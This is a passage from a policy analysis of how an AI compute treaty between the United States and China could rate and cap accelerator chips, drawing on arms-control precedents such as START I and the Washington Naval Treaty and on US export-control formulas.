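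Critics focused on how each side could use the allowance it saved. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) called the bomber count "fake" and pointed out that, without START I's separate limit on missiles, the saved warheads could go onto fast ballistic missiles. The New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* doubted that the treaty would necessarily reduce deployed warheads. The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* warned that a state could put intercontinental missiles on aircraft and count them at the bomber discount. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that START I had undercounted bomber weapons too, and that the United States had learned a lot about what Russian bombers could carry from 15 years of implementing that treaty.

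The reply is reasonable as a defense of American knowledge, but it does not address the incentive. A compute treaty would create the same incentive if it gave a low rating to chips suited to inference, because the owner could use the saved points for training chips.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 covered ships that differed in size, speed, armor and range. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, and Japan 315,000. Each navy could divide its total among ships of up to 35,000 tons. Navies had been quoting displacement (in effect, a ship's weight) with different amounts of fuel on board, so the treaty defined a standard displacement, which included the crew, ammunition and stores but excluded fuel and reserve boiler water.

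Leaving out fuel suited Britain and the United States, whose ships had to cross oceans and would otherwise have used some of their tonnage for fuel. By commonly cited figures, a British County-class cruiser rated at about 10,000 tons displaced more than 13,000 fully loaded. Designers could increase a ship's range without using up tonnage, and could put any weight they saved elsewhere into guns, engines or armor. A peak-speed rating would similarly leave out memory and links, so designers could add more of both without raising a chip's rating.

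| Treaty | Item | Counted as | Real capacity | Count as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START I | American cruise-missile bomber | 10 warheads | up to 20 | 50% |
| START I | Soviet cruise-missile bomber | 8 warheads | up to 16 | 50% |
| New START | Heavy bomber | 1 warhead | up to 16–20 | 5–6% |
| Washington Naval Treaty | County-class cruiser | 10,000 tons | over 13,000 loaded | about 75% |

The naval rule also rewarded false declarations. Each navy had to report the displacement of its new ships, but the others had no right to inspect them. Italy's Zara-class cruisers were officially 10,000 tons but are now generally thought to have displaced more than 11,000.

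### A sample table of ratings

The next table rates four chips by three methods, with the H100 set at 1,000 points. The peak rating is proportional to TPP. The benchmark rating is a guess at the result of a joint training test, since nobody has run one. It uses the earlier utilization figures for DeepSeek-V3 and Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE, and assumes that the H100 and the B200 achieve the same share of peak as DeepSeek's H800s. The negotiated rating is halfway between the other two.

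| Chip | Peak TPP | Training benchmark | Negotiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,528 | 2,528 | 2,528 |
| Ascend 910C | 789 | 682 | 735 |
| Ascend 950DT | 506 | 690 | 598 |

The 950DT's benchmark figure is the least certain. The chip would score 505 if it used about 17 percent of its FP8 peak in training, as DeepSeek's chips did, and 875 if it used 30 percent, the share Huawei reports for the 16-bit Pangu Ultra MoE run. The table uses the midpoint of these two scores.

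The Nvidia reference fleet is worth 252.8 million points by every method. The Ascend fleet is worth 78.9 million by peak TPP, 68.2 million by the benchmark and 73.5 million by the negotiated rating. If both sides were capped at the Nvidia fleet's total, China could add between 220,000 and 271,000 chips to its 100,000 910Cs. The last two columns compare the training speed of the enlarged 910C fleet with that of the Nvidia fleet, at current utilization and if Huawei's utilization rose to match Nvidia's.

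| Method | 910Cs allowed | Extra 910Cs | 950DTs allowed instead | 910C fleet's relative speed now | Relative speed at equal utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak TPP | 320,000 | 220,000 | 500,000 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Training benchmark | 371,000 | 271,000 | 366,000 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| Negotiated | 344,000 | 244,000 | 423,000 | 0.93 | 1.07 |

With the negotiated value, China would start about 7 percent behind and end up about 7 percent ahead if Huawei's software caught up. Each side could defend that result at home more easily than a 13 percent deficit or a 16 percent surplus.

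A negotiated table can also correct a formula's known mistakes. TPP rates the 950DT too low because it doesn't count the benefit of FP8, and negotiators could raise that chip's rating without changing the formula for every other chip. But only bargaining would determine the new rating, so it would help if they published the measurements they started from.

Each rating should apply to a chip type, regardless of which country owns the chips. START I could assign different values to American and Soviet bombers because each side flew only its own, but China uses Nvidia chips as well as Chinese ones. At the negotiated ratings, a Chinese fleet of 200,000 910Cs, 100,000 950DTs and 40,000 H100s would be worth 246.8 million points, which would leave room for about 2,400 B200s.

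### What counts as a new type

Under a fixed rating, an owner could give an old chip a new name to get a lower rating, or improve a chip and keep its old name. START I mainly had to prevent the first of these. The U.S. State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions* lists the differences that made a missile a new type, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* explains that the thresholds were high enough that meeting them required serious engineering and flight tests. The table lists possible equivalents for accelerators.

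| START I: a missile is a new type if it differs in | Possible rule for accelerators |
|---|---|
| Number of stages | Number of logic dies |
| Type of propellant in any stage | Process node, or a number format the chip handles natively |
| Launch weight or length, by at least 10 percent | Total logic die area, by at least 10 percent |
| First-stage diameter, by at least 5 percent | No equivalent needed |
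| Throw-weight (roughly, payload), by an increase of at least 21 percent, with a first stage at least 5 percent longer or shorter | Peak dense speed in any format, by an increase of at least 10 percent |

These rules would sort most existing chips sensibly. The 910C would be a different type from the 910B because it has two logic dies, and the B300 from the B200 because it is faster in FP4. The A800 would share a rating with the A100, since only its links are slower. Huawei's 950PR and 950DT would also share a rating because they have the same compute die, even though their memory differs. The 10 percent threshold would even separate two versions of the B200, whose published speeds are 2,250 and 2,500 teraFLOPs per second.

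An increase in throw-weight could make a missile a new type but a decrease could not, and the suggested speed rule for chips works the same way. A slower version of a chip would keep the original rating unless the owner had physically disabled part of it, as the previous section proposed. START I treated warhead reductions similarly. In 1987 the parties assigned seven warheads to the Soviet SS-N-18 missile. In 1990 Moscow said it had reduced every SS-N-18 to three and destroyed the platforms that held seven, and the treaty then listed the missile at three. For later reductions of more than two warheads per missile, the treaty required each side to destroy the old platforms.

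The treaty also barred each side from basing land-based missiles of the same type together if they had different numbers of warheads. A compute treaty could likewise require each side to keep full-speed and reduced-speed versions of a chip in separate buildings, so that inspectors would not have to tell them apart rack by rack.

Each side would also need some freedom to develop chips. START I exempted a prototype missile from the main limits until its owner had deployed a launcher for it or flight-tested more than 20 of the missiles. A compute treaty could exempt the first few hundred engineering samples of a new chip if the owner declared their locations.

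### Exhibitions and sample tests

START I required each side to exhibit every type of missile so that the other could check its declared characteristics. A separate agreement let both sides start these exhibitions before the treaty took effect. For accelerators, each side could exhibit one complete system per type, let the other choose which chips to open, and run the tests described in the section on observation.

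Later checks could be quick if the rating depended on peak speed. Multiplying two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices takes about 1.1 trillion operations, which a 910C would finish in 1.4 milliseconds at its rated speed. An inspector could repeat this thousands of times in a few minutes on each sampled chip. A full training benchmark takes weeks, so inspectors could hardly repeat it at every site.

START I also counted every bomber of a type as equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles if one of them was, unless inspectors could tell the others apart. Similarly, if one 910C exceeded its rated speed in a test, a compute treaty could apply the higher speed to all of them. Suppose China had filled its cap with 320,000 of these chips, rated at 780 teraFLOPs per second, and a sample ran at 1,000. The cap would then allow only about 250,000, so China would have to retire about 70,000.

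Inspectors could save time by counting racks instead of chips. START I counted each launcher in service as containing a missile, even when the missile was away for maintenance, so there was no point in claiming that a silo was empty. New START counted only the launchers that held missiles, according to *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*. The START I approach would suit a standard system such as the NVL72, which could always count as 72 chips, but it would work less well for servers with varying numbers of chips.

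### Software gains after rating

The treaty would have to distinguish software that improves a chip's utilization from software that raises its peak speed. If a new program raised a 910C's utilization from 30 to 35 percent, its peak speed would stay the same, and so should its rating. If a firmware update switched on dormant arithmetic units or added a native FP8 mode, the chip would meet the definition of a new type and need a new rating.

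This distinction is easy to apply to peak ratings but hard to apply to benchmark ratings, and the negotiated values in the sample table partly have the same problem. The parties could fix the software version used in the benchmark and leave later gains to scheduled reviews, so that owners would not face a lower cap each time their programmers improved the software.

### Defaults for new and undeclared chips

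START I's rule for new missiles started from the largest number of warheads with which a type had flown. To stop a side from testing a large missile with very few warheads, the negotiators added a minimum based on weight:

**Minimum warheads = 40 percent of throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest warhead tested, rounded down**

The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of a missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and warheads of 100 kilograms each. Forty percent of the throw-weight divided by the weight of one warhead is 4.4, so the missile counts as having at least four warheads. Modern missiles use roughly half their throw-weight for warheads, but Soviet negotiators insisted on 40 percent because some of their designs were less efficient.

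Die area could provide a similar minimum for chips:

**Minimum speed = 40 percent × logic die area × B200's BF16 speed per square millimeter**

For a 910C this gives 782 to 817 teraFLOPs per second, depending on the B200's exact die size. The chip's real rating is 780, so Huawei would have the same complaint as the Soviet negotiators and might ask for 35 percent, which gives about 700. The floor would not catch every false declaration. A chip of the same size that performed 1,500 teraFLOPs per second could still pass if declared at 800, so the parties would also need to test it.

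The treaty could put the burden of proof on the owner of any undeclared chip. START I treated any bomber with a planform area (the area of its outline seen from above) of more than 310 square meters as a heavy bomber unless its owner satisfied the other side that it was not. A compute treaty could presume that any large logic die with stacked memory was an accelerator and apply the B200-based default from the previous section until the owner documented the chip.

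### Settling disputes

START I created a Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which met whenever either side asked. It had no outside judge, so the two governments had to settle disputes by agreement. For a new missile whose front section had a fundamentally new design, the tested number applied until they agreed, and each side could introduce no more than two such types. If the dispute was about an entirely new kind of weapon, the owner had to try to resolve it but did not have to delay deployment.

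This arrangement gave the owner little reason to hurry. A compute treaty would have the same problem if a new chip had no points until both sides agreed on them. The highest speed measured in a joint test would be a better provisional rating, because neither side could change it by making an extreme demand. An owner who refused the test would have to accept the default for undeclared chips.

The commission would also be busier than its predecessor, because Nvidia and Huawei both plan to release new accelerators every year. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues would give control of the agreement to an executive council initially made up of the United States and China. A dispute about Nvidia's or Huawei's chips would therefore go to the two states with the most at stake. One alternative is final-offer arbitration, in which each side submits a number and a neutral panel must choose one of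 the two. Extreme numbers are likely to lose, so both sides have a reason to submit moderate ones. But Washington and Beijing would first have to find a panel that both trusted with chip specifications.

### The incentive to understate

The main objection to agreed ratings is that each side will understate the speed of its own chips. If China got the 910C's peak rating reduced by 10 percent, it could own about 356,000 of them under the sample cap instead of 320,000. Both sides have this incentive, but Nvidia would find it harder to understate its chips' speed because it advertises its chips to customers around the world.

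Letting the other side run the tests seems an obvious answer, but it has a weakness. American engineers with little experience of Huawei's software might get poor results from an Ascend chip, and Huawei would gain by not helping them. The rating should therefore be the highest of several figures:

**Rated speed = the highest of the declared speed, the fastest speed either side has measured and the minimum from die area**

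An uncooperative owner could then keep the measured speed low but could not bring the rating below its own declaration or the area minimum. Advertised speeds could count as declarations, which would set Huawei's interest in selling chips against its government's interest in a low rating. Counting advertised speeds would not help with a chip that a state designed in secret for its own data centers and slowed during tests. Inspectors would have to examine a sample chip for unused circuits.

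A treaty could also let each owner choose from options that both sides have fixed in advance. START I did this in a small way. Some American B-52H bombers could carry 12 long-range nuclear cruise missiles and others 20. Once the United States had more than 150 cruise-missile bombers, each additional B-52H would count as 20 unless Washington disclosed more by declaring the two versions separately. For chips, a state could keep a design secret and accept a high default rating, or open the chip to testing and receive a lower rating if the results supported it. An owner with a slow chip would have good reason to choose testing.

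Letting each side choose its rating method would be riskier. If China could choose a method for each chip, it would take the benchmark for the 910C and peak TPP for the 950DT, and get the larger allowance both times. Requiring one method for all of a side's chips would prevent that. But China could still choose peak TPP and build 500,000 950DTs, which would train about 36 percent faster than the Nvidia fleet if the benchmark guess is right.

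## Combining several limits

A single rating limits only the quantities it includes. If the parties rate chips by arithmetic speed, an owner who has reached the cap can still add faster memory or better links, and if they count memory, the owner can increase arithmetic speed. The obvious response to this substitution is to limit several quantities at once, but how well that works depends on how the treaty combines the limits.

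### Substitution

Nvidia's H100 and H200 have the same arithmetic speed because they use the same logic die. The H100 has five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, while the H200 has six of a more advanced type, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. Under a cap on TPP, a state could replace every H100 with an H200 without using any more of its allowance. The new chips would have 43 percent more memory bandwidth and could generate answers up to 43 percent faster when bandwidth limits the speed.

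The H20 is a more extreme example, because it has much less arithmetic capacity than the H100 but is still faster on some work. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* puts its peak output in tokens per second 20 percent above the H100's. The roofline formula predicts nearly the same gain, 19 percent, from the two chips' memory bandwidths.

A state under a bandwidth cap could also shift effort in the other direction, swapping 950DTs for a larger number of 950PRs to gain arithmetic capacity, as the Ascend 950 example showed.

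Adding more of an uncapped quantity stops improving performance once the capped quantity becomes the bottleneck. An H200 trains on large batches no faster than an H100, because its arithmetic units are already busy and the extra memory bandwidth goes unused.

### Four ways to combine limits

Suppose a treaty limits two quantities, arithmetic and memory bandwidth. Let c be a fleet's total arithmetic divided by the agreed ceiling on arithmetic, and let b be its total bandwidth divided by the agreed ceiling on bandwidth. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the importance the parties give to arithmetic.

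| Form | Formula | Trades it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ceilings | c ≤ 1 and b ≤ 1 | None |
| Any-one trigger | Covered if c > 1 or b > 1 | None below the line |
| Weighted sum | wc + (1 − w)b ≤ 1 | A fixed amount of one for a fixed amount of the other |
| Weighted product | c^w × b^(1−w) ≤ 1 | A percentage of one for a percentage of the other |

Separate ceilings and the any-one trigger take effect at the same point, since an owner that must keep its fleet under both ceilings breaks the rule as soon as the fleet exceeds either. But a ceiling forbids the extra hardware, while a trigger usually imposes a duty such as registration or inspection, after which the owner may add as much hardware as it likes.

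A rule is much weaker if it covers only hardware that exceeds both ceilings, rather than either one. The American export rule of October 2022 covered only chips that exceeded both, so Nvidia could avoid it with the A800 by slowing only the links between chips.

The weighted forms do permit trades. The next table assumes equal weights and an owner who gives up bandwidth to gain arithmetic.

| Bandwidth used, as a share of its ceiling | Arithmetic under separate ceilings | Under a weighted sum | Under a weighted product |
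|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 100% | 120% | 125% |
| 50% | 100% | 150% | 200% |
| 10% | 100% | 190% | 1,000% |

The last row exaggerates the danger, because chips with so little bandwidth would spend most of their time waiting for data. The earlier roofline example gives a more realistic limit. In it, large-batch training performs about 2,700 operations per byte, and a B200 needs only 313 to reach its peak. If the ceilings matched the balance of a B200, an owner who redesigned its chips only for this kind of training could do 1.8 times as much of it under the weighted sum and almost three times as much under the product. Redesigning them in the other direction, to write answers for 32 users at a time, would bring similar gains. Nobody sells chips that lopsided, but a treaty would give designers a reason to make them.

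### The American rule of January 2026

The United States already uses two ceilings for chip exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips going to users in China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* gives the figures for the Bureau's two example chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

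| Chip | TPP | Share of TPP ceiling | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Share of bandwidth ceiling | Can qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 75% | 4,800 | 74% | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 99% | 6,000 | 92% | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 40,000 | 190% | 8,000 | 123% | No |

The MI325X is as close to the TPP ceiling as the H20 was to an earlier one, but for a different reason. The rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, so BIS probably set the ceiling to fit the chip.

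The regulation requires a chip to be below both ceilings, but the Council on Foreign Relations summarizes it as requiring a chip to be below one "or" the other. On that reading, a chip with all of the B200's arithmetic performance would qualify if its maker cut the bandwidth from 8,000 to 6,400 gigabytes per second. A treaty in two languages would need to be very clear about whether a chip must meet both limits or only one.

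The definition of memory bandwidth is broader than the one for HBM. It includes every memory chip that the processor reads, inside or outside the package, except memory reached over the processor's links if that traffic already counts as link bandwidth. All memory traffic is therefore counted in one category or the other. But the rule sets no ceiling on link bandwidth, so a designer could keep memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and supply the rest from shared memory over the links. The proposed SAFE Chips Act in the US Senate would close this gap. According to Tom's Hardware, it would cover a chip that exceeds any one of five limits, including one on memory and link bandwidth added together. The license requirement that Washington imposed on the H20 in April 2025 also mentioned that combination.

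The January rule also limits volume. For each product, exports to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States. BIS describes this limit in its summary as a share of the product shipped, but the regulation defines it as a share of aggregate TPP. The two measures are identical for one model with a fixed TPP, but they could differ if one application covered faster and slower versions.

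Unlike the two ceilings, this limit blocks the export of chips designed only for China. Such a chip has no American sales, so its export allowance, which is half of those sales, is zero. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* points out that the rule therefore ends the sale of cut-down chips made for China, and that it also hurts small companies, which would first have to win American customers from Nvidia and AMD. If the same condition had applied in 2022, Nvidia would have had little reason to design the A800.

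The policy does not cap China's computing power. The limit applies to each product separately and does not cover Huawei's chips, and American officials decide each license at their discretion. The Council on Foreign Relations calls the policy incoherent, because strict enforcement would probably block most exports, while loose enforcement would leave the security concerns unaddressed. That criticism is mainly about the conditions other than the pair of ceilings, which is the part a treaty could most easily borrow.

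### The MIRI draft's memory trigger

The MIRI draft uses an any-one trigger to decide which clusters need monitoring. Its first version covered any cluster with more arithmetic capacity than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues later added the memory of 16 H100s as an alternative limit, so a cluster now needs monitoring if it has more than 253,184 TPP or more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory.

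The next table shows how many chips it takes to pass each trigger. The last column gives the cluster's arithmetic when monitoring begins, as a share of the TPP limit.

| Chip | Chips to pass the TPP trigger | Chips to pass the memory trigger | Share of TPP limit when monitoring begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 17 | 17 | 106% |
| Nvidia B200 | 7 | 7 | 111% |
| Nvidia VR200 (Rubin) | 2 | 5 | 111% |
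| Ascend 910C | 21 | 11 | 54% |
| Ascend 950DT | 32 | 9 | 28% |
| Ascend 960PR | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| Ascend 960DT | 16 | 5 | 32% |

Nine 950DTs carry 1,296 gigabytes of memory, just over the limit, but have a combined TPP of only 72,000. Epoch AI uses a 96-gigabyte version of the chip in part of its production estimate, and it would take 14 of those to exceed the memory limit.

For the B200, the TPP limit is slightly tighter than the memory limit. Six chips reach 95 percent of the TPP limit and 90 percent of the memory limit, and a seventh exceeds both. For the slower version of the B200, at 2,250 teraFLOPs per second, the memory limit is tighter. Seven of those chips have a TPP of 252,000, slightly under the limit, so only their memory would bring them under monitoring.

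Even the H100's TPP varies slightly with the number format, from 15,824 in 16 bits to 15,832 in eight, and American export rules use the highest score. By that score, 16 H100s slightly exceed a limit that Scher and colleagues set at 16 H100s. The draft would have to specify which number format applies.

The memory trigger makes the rule less even between the two sides. With the TPP trigger alone, the largest unmonitored clusters would be six B200s or 31 950DTs, which have almost the same peak speed in FP8 (30 and 31 petaFLOPs per second). Adding the memory trigger shrinks the Chinese cluster to eight chips and 8 petaFLOPs per second, while the American one stays the same. Beijing could reasonably complain, though it would lose privacy for small clusters rather than the right to own chips.

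The memory trigger is meant to hinder distributed training. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that the trigger makes evasion roughly 50 percent more expensive, because an arithmetic limit alone misses older chips with plenty of memory. A determined state could afford the extra cost, so the trigger is better seen as support for inspections than as a barrier.

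### Ranking the Ascend 960PR and 960DT

Huawei's next two chips show how much the form of the rule matters. On the roadmap that Tom's Hardware reported, the 960PR has twice the 960DT's speed in FP4, which gives it a TPP of 32,000 against 16,000. The 960DT has four times the memory bandwidth, at 9.6 terabytes per second against 2.4. Each would exceed a different American ceiling. The 960PR would be about 52 percent over the limit on TPP, and the 960DT would be about 48 percent over the limit on bandwidth.

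Suppose a treaty set fleet ceilings at 100,000 times the American figures, or 2.1 billion TPP and 650 petabytes per second. The table shows how many of each chip a state could own if it owned no other kind. The last two rows use equal weights.

| Rule | 960PRs | 960DTs | Chip that counts for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP only | 65,600 | 131,300 | 960PR |
| Bandwidth only | 270,800 | 67,700 | 960DT |
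| Separate ceilings | 65,600 | 67,700 | 960PR, barely |
| Any-one trigger | 65,600 before coverage | 67,700 before coverage | 960PR, barely |
| Weighted sum | 105,600 | 89,300 | 960DT |
| Weighted product | 133,300 | 94,300 | 960DT |

Changing the weights could reverse the order of the last two rows. The 960PR counts for more under the sum if arithmetic has over 59 percent of the weight, and under the product if it has over two-thirds. The ceilings affect the 59 percent threshold but not the two-thirds threshold, so negotiators would have one less thing to argue about if they used a product.

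The two chips should count the same for large-batch training in FP8, because both perform 2 petaFLOPs per second. Separate ceilings come closest to this result, but only by coincidence. If the bandwidth ceiling were twice as high, a state could own 131,300 of the 960DTs but still only 65,600 of the 960PRs.

Under separate ceilings, a state can get more FP8 speed from a mixed fleet than from either chip alone. A fleet of only 960PRs would leave most of the bandwidth allowance unused, and a fleet of only 960DTs would leave some of the TPP allowance unused. With 36,300 PRs and 58,600 DTs, about 94,900 chips in total, a state would reach both ceilings exactly and have 40 percent more FP8 speed than the best single-model fleet. Separate ceilings therefore prevent trades between quantities, but they give an advantage to an owner who buys specialized chips, which Huawei already designs, in the right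 proportions.

With a weighted product, the treaty must also say whether inspectors multiply each chip's figures and add the results, or add each figure across the fleet and multiply the totals. For equal numbers of the two chips, the chip-by-chip method gives a total 12 percent lower. It would give a score of zero to a chip with no attached memory, such as Groq's, however fast its arithmetic. Multiplying fleet totals avoids both problems. A weighted sum gives the same answer with either method.

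### What extra limits cost

Each added quantity must also be verified. Under the January rule, an independent laboratory must confirm a chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth and memory capacity, using samples it chooses, before the chip can be shipped to China. The extra measurements add little work once engineers have the chip. Choosing the laboratory is harder, because the Bureau of Industry and Security requires one that has its headquarters in the United States and tests there, and Beijing would be very unlikely to send it Huawei's chips. A treaty would need the kind of joint testing described earlier.

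Separate ceilings tolerate poor measurements better than weighted formulas do. If a fleet's measured bandwidth is 65 percent of its allowance, inspectors do not need to know whether the true figure is 60 or 70. Under a sum or a product, the same error changes the result.

Fairness is a bigger problem. Suppose the parties want equal limits and set each ceiling at the total of the Nvidia reference fleet. Each added ceiling can then only lower the number of 910Cs that China may own or leave it unchanged.

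| Ceilings | Ascend 910Cs allowed | Efficiency gap |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 320,000 | 1.0 |
| TPP and memory bandwidth | 250,000 | 1.3 |
| TPP, memory bandwidth and memory capacity | 150,000 | 2.1 |

The Nvidia side loses nothing, because its fleet defines the limits. In general, the efficiency gap of such a package equals the largest gap among its units. Negotiators who start with a fair limit and add another to be thorough may therefore make the treaty less fair.

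They could instead raise the bandwidth ceiling to about 1,026 petabytes per second, enough for 320,000 910Cs. But the Nvidia fleet would use only 78 percent of that, so the ceiling would not limit a fleet of B200s, and the United States could switch to chips with 28 percent more bandwidth before reaching it. Setting a different ceiling for each side would solve this problem for these two chips, but not if the Chinese fleet included Nvidia chips.

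With a weighted sum, the two sides would face the same problem as a negotiation over one number, the share of the weight given to TPP rather than bandwidth. If the limit were based on the Nvidia fleet, China could own 320,000 910Cs with all the weight on TPP and 250,000 with all of it on bandwidth. Each ten percentage points shifted from bandwidth to TPP would allow China roughly 7,000 more chips. The choice of weight matters much more for newer hardware. If the limit were based on 100,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, China could own between 480,000 and 1.75 million 950DTs, depending on the weight. Each side would choose the weight that suited its own chips and then look for a technical argument to defend it.

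### How many limits each kind of cap needs

One limit on peak arithmetic speed is probably enough to cap a country's total training capacity. Large-batch training depends mainly on arithmetic, and a second ceiling would add more unfairness than protection. Memory is worth adding as a trigger for monitoring small clusters, which is how the MIRI draft uses it. The case for a bandwidth ceiling would be stronger if training used more reinforcement learning.

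At declared sites, the MIRI draft would let its technical body restrict the links between chips, as well as the chips' arithmetic rate, memory bandwidth or number formats, to block forbidden training. The two countries' fleets would not need the same settings, which avoids the argument over ceilings, but this approach requires control over how the chips run.

A cap on inference needs at least two limits, one on arithmetic for reading prompts and one on memory bandwidth for writing answers. Adding link bandwidth to memory bandwidth, as the Senate bill does, would also cover shared memory and would barely affect fairness between the reference fleets. A B200 has 9.8 terabytes per second of combined bandwidth and a 910C has about 4.0, which gives the same efficiency gap of 1.3 as memory bandwidth alone.

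Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index also includes memory capacity, and it is less obvious that a treaty should. When a chip fills its memory with users' caches and bandwidth limits its speed, its output is roughly:

**Tokens per second ≈ (memory bandwidth ÷ cache per user) × (1 − share of memory taken up by parameters)**

A B200 that holds 70 gigabytes of parameters and gives each user a 2.7-gigabyte cache could serve 45 users and write about 1,900 tokens per second in total. Doubling the memory bandwidth would double that output. Doubling the memory capacity would make room for 116 users but raise the output only to about 2,400 tokens per second, and each user would wait about twice as long for each token. Capacity matters more when the parameters nearly fill the memory, but an owner can spread the model over more chips so that the parameters take up less of each chip's memory.

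## Keeping a unit valid as chips change

Negotiators can fit their weights and ceilings only to chips they know about. American export officials have faced this problem since the early 1990s. They replaced one formula for computing power with another that would rate most of the chips covered by a modern AI treaty at or near zero.

### Two earlier formulas for computers

From 1991 to 2006, the United States used a score called Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP) to decide which computers needed an export license. Its unit was the MTOPS, or one million theoretical operations per second. In its commonly cited form, the formula for one processor is:

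**CTP = millions of operations per second × (1/3 + word length ÷ 96)**

An operation's weight depends on its word length, which is the number of bits in each number. A 64-bit operation counts in full, and a 16-bit operation counts as half. In a computer with several processors, the fastest one counts in full and the others count for less.

Officials had to keep raising the threshold. According to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia could import computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a license from January 1996, and up to 28,000 from August 2000. In January 2002 the threshold rose to 190,000. Over those six years it doubled, on average, about every 15 months.

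Each increase depended on a guess about what would soon be on sale. The 28,000 figure was slightly above the rating of an eight-processor machine that the industry expected in early 2001. For the 2002 increase, the government told Congress that 32-processor servers rated near 190,000 MTOPS would be widely available within months. For *Export Controls* (2002), GAO checked with the ten companies on the government's list and found only one that made such a server.

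Raising the thresholds could not fix the problems with the MTOPS formula. Officials, companies and academics who met in 1997 found that computers' real performance differed from their MTOPS ratings by up to a factor of two. Buyers could also link ordinary computers into clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. Cheap processors had gained fast operations on short numbers for multimedia, which inflated their ratings without helping much with scientific work.

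In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls, agreed on a new formula called Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) adopted it the following April:

**APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ**

R is a processor's peak speed on numbers of at least 64 bits, in trillions of operations per second. W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a long list of numbers, and 0.3 for any other kind. The weights are a fixed correction for utilization, because vector machines came closer to their peak speed on real applications. The weights can reverse a ranking, as in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), where a Cray computer with 1,024 vector processors scores 16.6 and one with 4,096 ordinary processors scores 6.4, although the second has the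 higher unweighted peak.

With APP, regulators largely stopped trying to measure the combined performance of clusters. APP adds up the performance of processors connected by a manufacturer's own high-speed network, but not of servers connected by a standard network such as Ethernet or InfiniBand. A cluster of four-processor servers therefore scores about 0.006 no matter how many servers it has, far below the 2006 licensing threshold of 0.75.

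The new formula also left out arithmetic on short numbers, which AI now depends on. A processor without 64-bit arithmetic scores zero. Tom's Hardware lists no format longer than 32 bits for any Ascend chip from the 910C onward, so the Ascend reference fleet would apparently score zero. The H800 add-in card, with its reduced 64-bit speed, would score only 0.24.

When officials restricted AI chips in 2022, they went back to counting operations in short number formats. The table shows how much one operation counts under each formula, relative to a 64-bit operation.

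| Length of number | CTP | APP | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 bits | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 8 bits | 0.42 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 4 bits | 0.38 | 0 | 0.06 |

A 4-bit operation counts three-quarters as much as a 16-bit one under CTP and a quarter as much under TPP. The earlier estimate of its value in training was about 0.7 of a 16-bit operation, so on this point CTP, the abandoned formula, suits AI better than the current one. This is a coincidence, because CTP dates from 1991, when nobody was training models in 4 bits.

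More than eight years passed between the 1997 meeting and the change of formula, and the states involved were deciding only what to sell to others. A treaty that limits its parties' own computers would probably take longer to change.

The Bureau also had to convert several smaller thresholds. For each one, it found a chip whose CTP matched the old limit, calculated that chip's APP and rounded up. Treaty parties would find this harder because the result depends on which chip they use. For example, converting a cap of 4 billion TPP, the total of the Nvidia reference fleet, into a cap on memory bandwidth would give 800 petabytes per second using the B200, 1,026 using the 910C and 2,000 using the 950DT.

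### Gaps between chips from 2025 to 2028

The size of Nvidia's lead depends on the unit and can shrink or grow. The table shows each Nvidia chip's figure divided by the Ascend chip's, using a number format that both chips support.

| Chips compared | Arithmetic | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 and 910C, 2025 | 3.2 (BF16) | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| VR200 and 950DT, end of 2026 | 17.5 (FP4) | 2.0 | 4.8–5.5 |
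| VR200 and 960DT, early 2027 | 8.8 (FP4) | 1.0 | 2.0–2.3 |
| Rubin Ultra and 970, 2028 | 2.5–5.0 (FP4) | about 0.9 | 1.5–2.8 |

All figures after the first row are announcements or forecasts. The VR200's bandwidth is a range because Tom's Hardware reported 19.2 terabytes per second and Epoch AI gives 22. The Rubin Ultra figures are Epoch AI's estimates. Nvidia may also ship its next generation, Feynman, in 2028.

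The jump from 3.2 to 17.5 comes partly from a change of format, since the B200 and the 910C have no 4-bit or 8-bit floating-point format in common. Nvidia's move from the B200 to the VR200 accounts for a factor of 3.5 in FP4, and the switch from the 910C in BF16 to the 950DT in FP4 accounts for the rest.

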